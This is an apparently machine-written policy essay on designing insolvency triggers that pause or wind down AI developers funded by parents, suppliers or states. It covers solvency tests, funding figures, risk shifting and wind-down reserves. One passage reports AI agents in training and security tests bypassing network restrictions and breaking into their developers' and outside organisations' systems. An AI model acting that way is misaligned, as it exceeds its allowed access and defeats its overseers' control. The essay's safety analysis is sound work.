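# Insolvency triggers for AI developers that depend on a parent company or a state

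## Insolvency, backers and the parts of a trigger

An insolvency trigger is a term in a contract, company charter or licence that takes effect when a company meets a stated test of financial failure. Lenders routinely use such terms. A borrower that stops paying, for example, may lose the right to borrow more or have to repay the whole loan at once. At a developer of advanced AI models, a trigger could pause the riskier work, or wind the company down in an orderly way, before a shortage of money led managers to cut safety staff or sell the models to whoever would pay. No developer appears to have published an agreement with such a term written for safety purposes, so any design is for now a proposal based on insolvency law, finance contracts and the rules for banks and mortgage agencies.

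Many AI developers rely on a backer (a parent company, investor, supplier or state) to cover the costs that their revenue does not. While the backer keeps paying, a developer can lose billions of dollars a quarter and still pass the ordinary tests of solvency. A trigger tied to outright failure may therefore take effect only when the backer stops paying, when there is little money left to close anything down properly.

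### Two ways to be insolvent

Insolvency is a financial condition, while bankruptcy, administration and liquidation are legal proceedings. A company can be insolvent for months without entering any of them, because its creditors have not noticed or would rather negotiate than sue. In the United States, a company can also file for bankruptcy before it is insolvent. A trigger tied to the condition can therefore take effect at a quite different time from one tied to a court filing.

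There are two standard tests. The payment-default test asks whether the developer has missed payments, or cannot pay its debts as they fall due (lawyers also call this second form the cash-flow test). The balance-sheet test asks whether its liabilities exceed its assets. A company can fail either one while passing the other. Take two invented companies, starting with Company A:

- It owns chips and buildings worth $500 million and has $10 million in the bank.
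- It owes $200 million in all.
- Of that debt, $40 million is due on Friday.

And Company B:

- It has $300 million in the bank and nothing else.
- It owes $900 million on a loan that matures in 2031.
- Until then it has to pay only $30 million a year in interest.

Company A's assets are worth $310 million more than its debts, so it passes the balance-sheet test. But it fails the payment-default test because it will default on Friday, and nobody can sell a data centre in a week. Company B owes three times what it owns, so it fails the balance-sheet test. If it spends money only on paying its debts, it will not miss a payment until 2031, so it passes the payment-default test unless the drafter extends that test to cover payments due several years ahead.

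If Company A has a rich parent that sends it $40 million on Thursday, the default never happens. If Company B has a rich parent that promises to repay the loan in 2031, the answer depends on the kind of promise. A guarantee that Company B could enforce in court is committed support, meaning backer funding that the developer can legally compel, but a supportive statement to the press is not. A more cautious drafter can write a test excluding support, which ignores all backer money that has not yet arrived, including money the backer has legally promised.

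### The parts of a trigger

Suppose a charter says that if the developer leaves an undisputed debt of more than $10 million unpaid for ten business days, and an outside accountant confirms it, an independent trustee may halt new training runs until the developer pays. This term has all the parts a trigger needs: an event (the unpaid debt), a way of measuring it (undisputed, above $10 million), someone to certify it (the accountant), a grace period (ten business days), someone who may act (the trustee), and a consequence (the halt).

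Whether a trigger takes effect can depend on how losses are measured. For the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Other reports put the loss for the same quarter at about $13.5 billion. Both figures are right. The smaller one leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal and adds that neither kind of operating loss equals cash spent. A trigger set at "a quarterly operating loss above $12 billion" would have taken effect only if the loss included pay in shares.

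The developer's own managers know its finances best but also have the most reason to delay bad news, so it makes sense to have an outsider certify the trigger event. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a $15 billion credit line from banks that works this way. The banks' security over the company falls away if at least two of the three main credit-rating agencies rate Anthropic investment grade, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026), so neither the borrower nor the banks make that judgement. The same arrangement would also work for a downgrade, but only if the developer has a rating. OpenAI has none from the major agencies, as Dina (2026) noted in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*.

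The grace period is the time allowed to correct the failure before the trigger takes effect. If the developer has a backer, it mostly gives the backer time to find the money, and a long enough period would let a willing backer rescue the developer every time.

The drafter of a trigger can make its consequence automatic or leave it to someone's discretion, but a person who would lose money from a pause has a reason to waive it. The consequence can also be much milder than a pause. For example, the interest rate on the notes Anthropic can issue to the chipmaker Broadcom rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026).

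### Where a trigger can sit

A loan agreement is the most familiar place to put a trigger. The lender has a contract, regular financial reports and lawyers who routinely enforce such terms. But the lender mainly wants its money back, and can agree to overlook a breach in return for a fee. The term also has force only while the loan matters to the borrower. When OpenAI closed its funding round in March 2026, it had a credit line of about $4.7 billion and had drawn none of it (OpenAI, 2026). Banks in that position can only threaten to withhold the credit.

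An investment agreement gives the holder more influence over the company itself. Investors in a startup usually insist on board seats and preferred shares, which carry extra rights, according to Fan and Nguyen's *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (2025). They can also pay in stages and attach conditions to later payments. Amazon agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI in the March round, but $35 billion of that depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Fan and Nguyen also explain that when a startup does badly and has to raise money on poor terms, the new investors may require the old ones to convert their preferred shares into common stock and accept a new board. A safety trigger attached to the old preferred shares could therefore disappear in the kind of crisis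 it was written for.

A compute contract, under which the developer rents chips and data centres, offers the most direct control, since a supplier that switches off capacity stops the training run. But a pause may not stop the payments, which can be very large. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is delivered, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, and that about 80% of this was non-cancellable or payable whatever the company used, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). A trigger in a compute contract therefore has to cover the payments as well as the chips, because halting a struggling developer's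 work while it still owes rent could push it closer to insolvency.

A company charter binds the developer whoever its lenders and suppliers are, and it can give the power to act to people with no money at stake. Anthropic already has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board through a special class of shares. But according to the same document, a company organised by the founders gets 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anyone drafting a charter trigger for a company with this structure would need to know whether that vote is enough to remove the trigger.

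The remaining instrument is a licence condition. A regulator could require a developer to meet a solvency test in order to operate, and the developer and its backer could not waive the test by private agreement. This works only where the law requires a licence. It is also awkward when the backer is a state, because the government enforcing the condition may be the one funding the developer.

### Kinds of dependence

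How a trigger should work depends on who funds the developer and why. In the simplest arrangement, a parent company owns the developer. SpaceX, for example, owns xAI, which develops the Grok models, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). SpaceX has an investment-grade credit rating and sold $25 billion of bonds in June 2026, according to The Business Times. Whether xAI can pay its debts therefore depends largely on what SpaceX chooses to do, and a trustee might learn very little from xAI's own accounts.

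Other developers depend on their suppliers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions, while Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion tied to performance targets. Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026) puts the amount Google can tie to revenue targets at $30 billion. Anthropic, in turn, has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, and in the first half of 2026 it earned 48% of its revenue through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A backer in this position is an owner, a creditor and a sales channel, and can keep the developer solvent by letting it pay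 a bill late.

Anthropic has plenty of cash. It held $131.7 billion at the end of June, and an investment manager quoted by The Business Times said it had "very strong liquidity and extraordinary future obligations". But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging demand growth by a year could bankrupt the company.

A state can own a developer outright or fund one it does not own, as is already happening at OpenAI. MGX, a fund backed by the United Arab Emirates, helped lead the March round, and investors from the Emirates were likely to be the largest backers of the round OpenAI was trying to close in the autumn, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*. That deal would also give OpenAI an option to lease computing capacity in the region, which would make the state's investors part of OpenAI's supply chain.

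People may expect somebody to rescue a developer although nobody has promised to. OpenAI is also an example of this, given the talk of a government backstop. This expectation can reassure lenders and customers, but the developer cannot enforce it, so it is not committed support. Even a binding promise may be owed to somebody other than the developer. Under a $63 billion financing deal from October 2026, a new company buys Broadcom's chips and leases them to Anthropic. If Anthropic fails to pay its rent, Broadcom must cover part of the shortfall, up to about $43 billion by the estimate in UA.News. That money protects the people who financed the chips, so Anthropic would still be insolvent even if Broadcom honoured its promise in full.

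### OpenAI in December 2026

The most closely watched kind of dependence is on repeated funding rounds, and OpenAI is the largest case. In 2025 the company made an operating loss of $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). Its reported net loss was nearly $39 billion, but much of the difference was an accounting adjustment. Both revenue and losses grew in 2026. Dina, citing The Information, reported that by early December OpenAI expected to use about $45 billion of cash over the year, some 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The third-quarter operating loss of $13.5 billion is consistent with that forecast, although operating loss and cash use are different measures.

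New investors have become harder to find. In September, OpenAI sought to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it cut the valuation to $1.25 trillion and, at the end of the month, the target to about $20 billion. It had secured about $11 billion by early November, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln* (2026). The round was still open at the start of December, and OpenAI had given investors more time. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*, relays two of the investors' complaints from the Financial Times, that the company's finances are opaque and that it is going through cash too quickly. If $45 billion is spread over 2026, it comes to $3.75 billion a month. At that rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months and $11 billion about three.

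OpenAI announced $122 billion of committed capital in March, and in September it was on track to use that up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). But Amazon's $35 billion share is conditional. Without it, the total falls to $87 billion, close to the $85 billion that OpenAI forecasts it will burn in 2026 and 2027 combined. This comparison is rough because it leaves out any cash the company held before March and counts spending from the first three months of the year, before the round closed. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's financial position at the end of 2027 depends heavily on whether Amazon's conditions are met.

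None of this makes OpenAI insolvent. The reports describe heavy spending and reluctant investors, but no missed payments. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reports that at the end of March OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities. It also had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for computing, that were not on its balance sheet. A balance-sheet test based on the accounts would not count those commitments.

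A young company that spends ahead of its revenue normally needs new capital, and it becomes insolvent only if the funding stops while its bills keep falling due. A trigger that treated this need as failure would also have caught Anthropic, which did not make an operating profit in any quarter until the spring of 2026 and completed a record stock-market listing in November. A drafter who wants to act before the cash runs out needs an event other than insolvency. The obvious candidate is a runway test, which checks whether cash on hand covers a stated period of spending plus the cost of winding down.

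## Deciding what the trigger should make the developer do

The number of months of spending that a runway test should cover depends on the trigger's purpose. A trigger may be meant to protect the developer's creditors, to keep a service running for customers, or to stop a company that is short of money from behaving dangerously. These purposes call for action at different times, and sometimes for opposite actions.

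### Creditors, customers and safety

Creditors want the developer to stop spending while it still has assets to hand over. A trigger that takes effect a few weeks before a default may be early enough for them. They do not particularly object to another training run if the resulting model would sell for a good price, and in a sale they would want the highest bid, whoever the bidder was.

Customers need more warning. If a bank checks for fraud with one developer's model and that developer fails, the bank has to choose, test and switch to a replacement, which can take months. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, points out that a firm can use a model that is accurate, fair and well documented and still have no rehearsed way to carry on if the supplier disappears. Many firms depend on the same few suppliers, so a failed developer's customers would probably all be looking for a replacement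 at once. Shelby sensibly wants each firm to prepare its own fallback, but the firm still needs enough notice from the developer to use it.

A safety trigger has to act earliest, while the developer is still paying everyone. Managers who cut security staff or skip tests do it to avoid missing a payment, so the damage may already have happened by the time they miss one. The trigger may also require things that creditors and customers would hate, such as holding back a finished model that would bring in revenue, or turning down the highest bid for the model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough computing power can run).

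An agreement should therefore state which of its purposes comes first when they conflict. The case for putting safety first rests on the claims that the owners of a failing company gamble and that companies short of money neglect safety.

### Why owners of a failing company gamble

Jensen and Meckling (1976) explained why nobody lends $100 million to an entrepreneur who has put in $10,000. The entrepreneur would have a strong reason to back long shots, because they would keep most of the gain if one succeeded and the lenders would bear most of the loss if it failed. Jensen and Meckling compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when your own possible loss is small. Economists now call this behavior risk shifting.

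Suppose an invented developer has two plans for the year. Under the careful plan it finishes its safety tests and ends the year with $1,000 million for certain. Under the rushed plan it releases a new model early, with a 40% chance of ending the year with $1,500 million and a 60% chance of ending it with $400 million. The rushed plan is worse on average, at $840 million. But the owners' choice depends on how much the company owes at the end of the year:

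| Debt | Plan | Owners' average share | Lenders' average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | Careful | $700 million | $300 million |
| $300 million | Rushed | $540 million | $300 million |
| $900 million | Careful | $100 million | $900 million |
| $900 million | Rushed | $240 million | $600 million |

With the smaller debt, rushing costs the owners $160 million, so they finish the tests. With the larger debt, rushing gains them $140 million and costs the lenders $300 million. The bet is the same in both cases, but with the larger debt the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

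Lenders can foresee this risk, and Jensen and Meckling noted that lenders will charge for it when they lend and write covenants (promises about how the borrower will behave) to limit it. But covenants that protected lenders completely would have to cover most of what the company does, and the lenders would end up more or less running it.

The people a dangerous model might harm are worse off than the lenders. They never agreed to the risk, they earn no interest for bearing it, and they can recover only what the company has left. Suppose the rushed release also carries a 5% chance of doing $10 billion of damage to outsiders, whether or not it succeeds commercially. The expected damage is $500 million, but the expected value of the heavily indebted owners' stake falls by only $12 million, from $240 million to $228 million, because they cannot lose more than that stake.

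Real developers fit this model imperfectly. OpenAI has had few lenders to shift risk onto, although its suppliers would bear some of the loss if it failed. Founders and staff may also be tempted to gamble on a long shot, because they usually hold common stock, and preferred shareholders normally get their money first if the company sells for a low price. A backer that has guaranteed the developer's debts has the opposite incentive, since it pays when the gamble fails. That incentive helps the lenders, but it helps outsiders only if the backer would have to compensate them too.

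### Evidence from factories and mines

No comparable data exist for AI developers, so the evidence that financial pressure harms safety comes from older industries. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics to company accounts for 2002 to 2009, giving 43,721 yearly records from 25,380 workplaces at 2,251 companies. Their main estimate compares each workplace with itself in other years, allowing for trends in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation (about 22% of its assets), the injury rate at its workplaces was 5.6% higher the following year, and the rate of injuries that kept someone off work was 6.5% higher. At the sample's average injury rate, a 5.6% increase is about one more injury a year for every 430 workers.

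A badly run company might both borrow more and injure more people, and Cohn and Wardlaw warn against reading this result as strong evidence that debt causes injuries. So they also studied three events that changed companies' cash for reasons that had little to do with safety:

- In 2004 the United States offered a tax break on foreign profits that companies brought home.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt companies with a lot of debt falling due.
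- Oil prices swung widely during the decade, which changed the cash available to the non-oil workplaces of companies that also produced oil.

In each case they compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones. Injuries fell when cash flow increased and rose when it decreased. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow corresponded to a change in injuries of 8.7% for the tax break, 11.9% for the credit crisis and 8.4% for oil.

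The estimates from three unrelated events agree in direction, which is reassuring, but each has weaknesses. The oil comparison covers affected workplaces at only 19 companies. The two groups of workplaces compared in the credit crisis were already on different trends before it began. The scaling depends on guesses about how much cash each event moved.

Spending on safety is easy to cut because it pays off slowly and its benefits are hard to measure. Cohn and Wardlaw give the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where an explosion killed 15 workers in 2005. The US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

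The timing of the effect matters to a drafter as much as its size. Most of these ordinary companies were presumably nowhere near default, yet higher debt was associated with more injuries for at least two years afterwards. A trigger based on a missed payment would come too late for most of this increase.

More money does not always make a company safer, however. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) followed US metal mines over three decades. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Stopping work for training costs more when the output is worth more. But when the price rose for a metal produced by a sister mine with the same parent company, injuries at the first mine fell, because the parent had more cash and the first mine had no new reason to produce faster.

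Of the findings in this research, that second result comes closest to the case of a developer with a backer. It suggests that a backer's money can improve safety if it doesn't come with pressure to speed up. Funding tied to revenue targets or technical milestones may act more like the rise in the price of what a mine produces, although nobody has tested this at an AI developer. A developer can also face both pressures at once if it is short of cash while demand for its product is booming.

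A safety trigger that only a lender can use might do harm. When a company breaks a loan covenant, its lenders gain power over it and press it to cut costs, and according to *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) this makes its workplaces more dangerous.

The mechanism probably carries over to AI, because testing, security and monitoring bring in no quick revenue and a developer can cut back on them without most customers noticing. The effect sizes do not carry over, and the incentive to cut safety spending could be stronger or weaker than in a factory. A company pays for its workers' injuries, partly through the higher wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw put the cost very roughly at $99,000 per injury. A developer may pay much less of the cost of the harm its model does to strangers. But safety staff are cheap next to computing, so a company using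 cash as fast as OpenAI would hardly delay running out of it by firing them. The bigger temptation is probably to save time by shortening the tests before a release that investors are waiting for.

### What could go wrong

The most serious objection is that a pause could cause the failure it anticipates. A developer that stops training gives investors less to invest in. It may also miss the milestones and targets on which its backers' later payments depend, such as Amazon's to OpenAI and Google's to Anthropic. Creditors and suppliers may also react to news of trouble. The *Wind-down Planning Guide* (2023) from the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, warns that they may demand immediate payment when a firm announces that it is winding down.

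The trigger should first impose the consequences that reduce revenue least. A freeze on new training runs, for example, leaves existing products on sale. It may also save cash, though less than one would hope, because much of a developer's computing is under contracts it can't cancel. The developer could use the idle capacity to serve customers or for safety research, or sublet it if the contract allows. Even so, anyone who adopts a trigger has to accept that it would sometimes stop a company that would otherwise have recovered.

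A known threshold can also make managers gamble earlier. If they see a freeze coming next quarter, they have a reason to rush out a product this quarter to raise cash. Using several small steps reduces this incentive, because crossing any one of them has milder consequences. It also helps if the first step protects safety spending and testing time.

Another worry is that a forced sale would pass the models to a less careful owner. People who expect an AI crash disagree about how such sales would go. Some expect larger companies to buy failed developers one at a time, such as Microsoft absorbing OpenAI. Others think one large failure would set off a cascade by destroying confidence in the other developers, since much of the industry's funding depends on promises of future returns. A participant in one such debate put the chance of a cascade at 25%. A cascade would be much worse for safety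 because several developers' models would be on sale at once and few bidders would be able to pay.

A developer that runs out of money will have to sell with or without a trigger. If it starts the sale while it still has cash, it can wait for a suitable buyer. The agreement can require the buyer to meet security conditions and, if no buyer meets them, require the developer to delete the weights. Creditors will resist deletion, because the weights may be the most valuable thing the company owns.

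A developer's financial health is also a poor indicator of how dangerous its models are. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) describes how AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests bypassed network restrictions between May and July 2026 and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched about 141,000 of its own test transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Both companies were well funded at the time, so a solvency test would not have stopped either of them. An insolvency trigger addresses only one cause of unsafe conduct, so a developer would still need limits based on what its models can do.

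Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction want a leading developer to go much further, by closing voluntarily and saying publicly that the technology is too dangerous. They answer the usual objection, that someone else would build it anyway, by saying that governments could hardly ignore such an announcement from a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Sceptics in the same debate say that the public would treat a warning from a loss-making company as an excuse for business failure. That seems right, and it makes an insolvency trigger a poor substitute for closing voluntarily. A developer that wants to send this message should do it while it can still afford to continue.

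### An order of consequences

These objections favour a sequence that starts with mild, reversible steps. In the example below, each stage depends on how many months the developer could keep spending at its current rate without touching its wind-down reserve. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Months of cash above the reserve | What changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and disclosure | Fewer than 18 | The trustee receives monthly cash forecasts, and the developer may not cut safety spending | Cash covers 18 months again |
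| Freeze on new training runs | Fewer than 12 | No new runs above a stated size, except to fix safety faults | Cash covers 15 months |
| Freeze on releases | Fewer than 6 | No new or more capable models go on sale, while existing ones continue | Cash covers 9 months and the trustee confirms that testing is complete |
| Wind-down | Fewer than 2 | The developer closes or sells its operations under a plan written in advance | It is final |

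Thresholds like these are expensive for a fast-growing company. At OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending, 12 months of cash would be $45 billion on top of the reserve, more than twice the $20 billion it was trying to raise in the autumn. A drafter could choose shorter periods, but would then rely on the developer to act quickly. The developer may never reach the later stages if a rich parent tops up its account every quarter or a state keeps rescuing it.

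A public announcement at the notice stage could start a rush of creditors demanding repayment, so it would be better for the developer to tell the trustee, the auditor and any regulator first. A company with listed shares may have less choice, because stock-market rules can require it to publish important news.

The training freeze comes before the release freeze partly because it costs less revenue and partly because it covers dangers that arise inside the company. OpenAI's agents caused their trouble during training and testing, so a ban on releases would not have prevented it. The agreement has to define a "new training run" by the amount of computing it uses, and specify whether the freeze covers further training of an existing model. Otherwise the developer could avoid the freeze by calling its next large run an update.

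During a wind-down, the developer can withdraw its models gradually. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer can restrict a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. It can block particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses or shut the model down. The same restrictions would work in a financial emergency, with emergency services and energy companies keeping access longest. The paper advises developers to write the power to impose them into customer contracts beforehand. These restrictions are largely useless for models whose weights the developer has already published, because anyone can keep running a copy.

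Stock exchanges automatically halt trading when prices fall to a level fixed in advance, and Rosenbacke and colleagues like this arrangement because nobody has to make the decision in a panic. That is a good reason to make the first three stages automatic, since the developer can reverse them. A wind-down is final, so people should decide whether to start one. A drafter could borrow the approach described in the FCA's *Observations on wind-down planning* (2022), a review of some of the UK's largest financial firms. Under that approach, reaching a numerical threshold does not close the firm, but the board must then show that the firm need not close. At an AI developer, the board would have to convince the trustee. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a power to stop is unproven until someone has used or tested it, so the developer should rehearse a short freeze while it is healthy.

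### What has to stay funded

Whatever else stops, five kinds of work have to continue until the end:

- Security of model weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model with no safeguards, so this work ends only when the developer has destroyed every copy or a buyer has taken responsibility for them.
- Monitoring. While any model is running, someone has to watch for misuse by customers and for misbehaviour by the developer's own agents.
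- Incident response. The developer needs people who can cut off access, repair systems and warn those affected at any hour.
- User data. The company may hold years of private conversations, which it has to return, delete or protect during a sale.
- Customer transition. Existing models have to keep working for a notice period so that customers can move.

Most of this depends on experienced staff, who are likely to leave first. Even at OpenAI, which had plenty of staff, engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand how serious it was until an audit in July. A developer that is closing has to pay its best security people extra to stay, as the FCA guide recommends for key employees of a financial firm.

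### Estimating the reserve

The FCA's guidance on winding down is a useful model because it addresses the same practical problem, how a firm can close without harming its customers. It does not require firms to have a plan and was not written with AI in mind, but it is still current. The FCA last updated its *Quick Reference Guide (QRG)* (2016) in June 2026, and the guide warns firms against deciding so late that they cannot afford an orderly closure.

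A firm first lists every payment it expects to make or receive while closing. Besides ordinary running costs, the FCA includes redundancy and retention pay, lawyers and other advisers, and penalties for ending leases and contracts early. The firm then puts them in date order. In its 2022 review, the FCA found that firms generally forecast cash daily for the first two weeks, weekly until the end of the third month, and monthly after that.

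The dates matter because a firm can run out of cash halfway through a closure that would have ended with money to spare. In a hypothetical example from the same review, a firm starts its wind-down with about £80 million, is down to £4 million by the fourth month, then sells some assets and finishes with £36 million. The closure has a net cost of £44 million, but a firm that started with only that much would have run out of cash in the second month, because it needed £76 million to reach the sale.

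The same method works for an AI developer. If Oₜ is the cash going out in month t and Iₜ is the cash a cautious accountant would expect to come in, the reserve R is the largest running shortfall at any point, plus a margin for error M:

R = max over n of [(O₁ − I₁) + … + (Oₙ − Iₙ)] + M

Here is a six-month closure for an invented developer, in millions of dollars:

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
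|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitoring and incident response | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| User data | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Serving customers until they move | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Retention pay, redundancy and advisers | 20 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Ending leases and contracts | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Payments from customers | −50 | −40 | −25 | −15 | 0 | 0 |
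| Sale of equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −150 |
| Running shortfall | 87 | 144 | 206 | 270 | 316 | 220 |

The closure costs $220 million overall, but the developer needs $316 million to get through the fifth month, and that assumes the equipment sells on time. If the sale falls through, the shortfall reaches $370 million. After a wider AI crash there might be few buyers for used chips, so a cautious drafter would leave the sale out of the calculation. If half the expected customer payments also fail to arrive, the developer needs another $65 million, which is a reasonable figure for M and makes the reserve $435 million. Keeping a secure copy of the weights for two more years, perhaps because a court wants it as evidence, would add $120 million at the same monthly cost.

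The wind-down also needs a definite end. A UK financial firm's wind-down ends when the FCA cancels its permission to operate, but an AI developer may have no licence to cancel. Its agreement could instead end the wind-down when an outside auditor confirms that the developer has deleted its user data and that every remaining copy of the weights has a responsible owner.

The developer has to set aside money for winding down while its finances are healthy. Many firms in the FCA review assumed they would start winding down with their current cash, even though a cash shortage might be the reason they were closing. The FCA saw better practice at firms that kept the money separate and required the board's approval to spend it. An AI developer should probably require the trustee's approval too, since its board may want to gamble with the money.

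A bank that lends to a company may have the right to take the company's deposits to repay the loan, even from a separate account. Anthropic has a credit line from several banks, so it would need to keep a reserve at a bank outside the lending group or have its lenders give up that right. The backer should not hold the reserve either. In *Assessing liquidity for orderly wind-down* (2022), a later review of ten insurance brokers, the FCA expected each firm to hold its own wind-down cash rather than leave it with its immediate parent.

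The largest developers differ most from the invented one in the cost of ending contracts. No reserve could pay off OpenAI's $665 billion of purchase commitments. A realistic reserve would pay for the five protected kinds of work and the staff who do them, and leave suppliers to claim what they are owed in insolvency proceedings, if a court allows it. But those suppliers also run the computers that the developer needs for monitoring and for serving customers while they move to other providers. The developer should pay for that small share of its computing in advance, under a separate contract, so that a supplier owed money under other contracts has less reason to switch it off.

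## Writing a payment-default test

A threshold measured in months of cash depends on a forecast, which managers can argue about for weeks. An unpaid bill is much harder to dispute, so a payment-default test is a useful backstop to the runway thresholds. Some drafters may prefer to use it alone.

The narrowest payment-default test covers one missed payment above a set sum. A wider one also covers default on the developer's debts to other creditors, which lenders call cross-default. The widest covers a general inability to pay debts as they fall due. A wider test can take effect earlier, but applying it requires more judgement.

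### One missed payment

Derivatives are contracts whose payments depend on something else, such as an interest rate. Under the industry's standard contract, ISDA's *2002 Master Agreement* (2016), a party is in default if it misses a payment of any size and still has not paid one business day after the other side gives notice. A bank statement can show whether the party paid, so nobody has to assess the company's finances.

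British law has a slower equivalent. Under section 123(1) of the *Insolvency Act 1986*, a creditor owed more than £750 can leave a written demand at the company's registered office. If the company neglects to pay or offer acceptable security for three weeks, the law deems it unable to pay its debts, even if it has plenty of money.

A payment-default test is easy to apply, but a company short of cash can choose which bills to pay. If the test covers one contract, the developer will pay that supplier first and keep others waiting, which could add to the pressure on safety spending. If it covers every contract, managers will cancel an outside security audit before they miss a payment that would halt training.

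### Default on other debts

Suppose a developer has a $200 million bank loan due in 2030, and it breaks a promise to deliver audited accounts by March. The bank can now demand the whole $200 million, even though the developer has not missed a payment.

ISDA's optional cross-default term covers this situation. It applies when a default on the party's other borrowing makes that debt repayable early or lets the lender demand early repayment, even if the lender never does. It also applies when the party fails to make payments on that borrowing by the end of any grace period. In both cases, the sums must reach a threshold the parties choose. Because companies often break loan conditions before they run out of cash, the term can apply well before the first missed payment.

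The ISDA wording has to be adapted for AI developers because its standard definition of the debts that can trigger a cross-default covers only borrowed money. In March 2026 OpenAI had purchase commitments but no debt, so it could have stopped paying all its chip suppliers without causing a cross-default. The definition has to include leases and computing contracts.

A payment-default test can also be too broad. GlobalCapital's *Liquidity & The ISDA Master Agreement* warns that some kinds of debt are prone to technical defaults, which the parties normally fix or waive but an aggressive dealer could use as an excuse to end the contract. It also describes dealers asking for a threshold of 2–3% of their own equity. This method works badly for a company valued on hopes about the future; for example, 2% of OpenAI's March valuation would be about $17 billion.

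Cross-default terms can also let one default set off others. If ten lenders each have such a term, a single late set of accounts may let all ten demand repayment. A safety trigger that only freezes training does not add another demand for cash, but the lenders' contracts may list a halt to the business as a default. The developer should get the lenders to exclude the freeze before it agrees to the trigger.

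### General inability to pay

The widest version of the test does not depend on any particular unpaid bill. The *Insolvency Act 1986* treats a company as unable to pay its debts if someone proves to a court that it is "unable to pay its debts as they fall due". ISDA's bankruptcy event uses similar words and also covers a company that admits in writing that it cannot pay its debts.

When creditors try to force a company into bankruptcy in the United States and the company objects, section 303(h) of the Bankruptcy Code requires them to show that it is "generally not paying" its debts as they become due. A British court considers instead whether the company can pay. A developer with three weeks of cash and no hope of more might therefore fail the British test today but pass the American one until its cash runs out.

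"Generally" leaves room for argument too. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts said in *Boston Beverage Corp. v. Turner* (1987) that there is "no mechanical rule". A judge in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Northern District of Ohio considered both the proportion of creditors who had gone unpaid and the dollar value of their debts (*In re Weldon F. Stump and Co., Inc*, 2005). For an AI developer, these two measures could give opposite results. A company that paid 199 small suppliers on time but missed a $300 million computing bill would leave only one creditor in 200 unpaid, but most of the money outstanding. A drafter should use dollar value.

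According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, creditors can also succeed under section 303(h) if a custodian took charge of the debtor's property in the 120 days before the petition, unless the custodian was only enforcing a claim over a smaller part of it.

### How far ahead to look

Re Cheyne Finance (2007), a leading English case on this question, was about a contractual trigger. Cheyne Finance was an investment vehicle that had borrowed to buy mortgage-backed and other securities. When credit markets froze, its receivers could pay the debts then due but expected to run short later. The contract required them to pay creditors differently if the vehicle was, or was about to become, unable to pay its debts as section 123(1) describes. The receivers had to ask a judge whether that test included debts not yet due.

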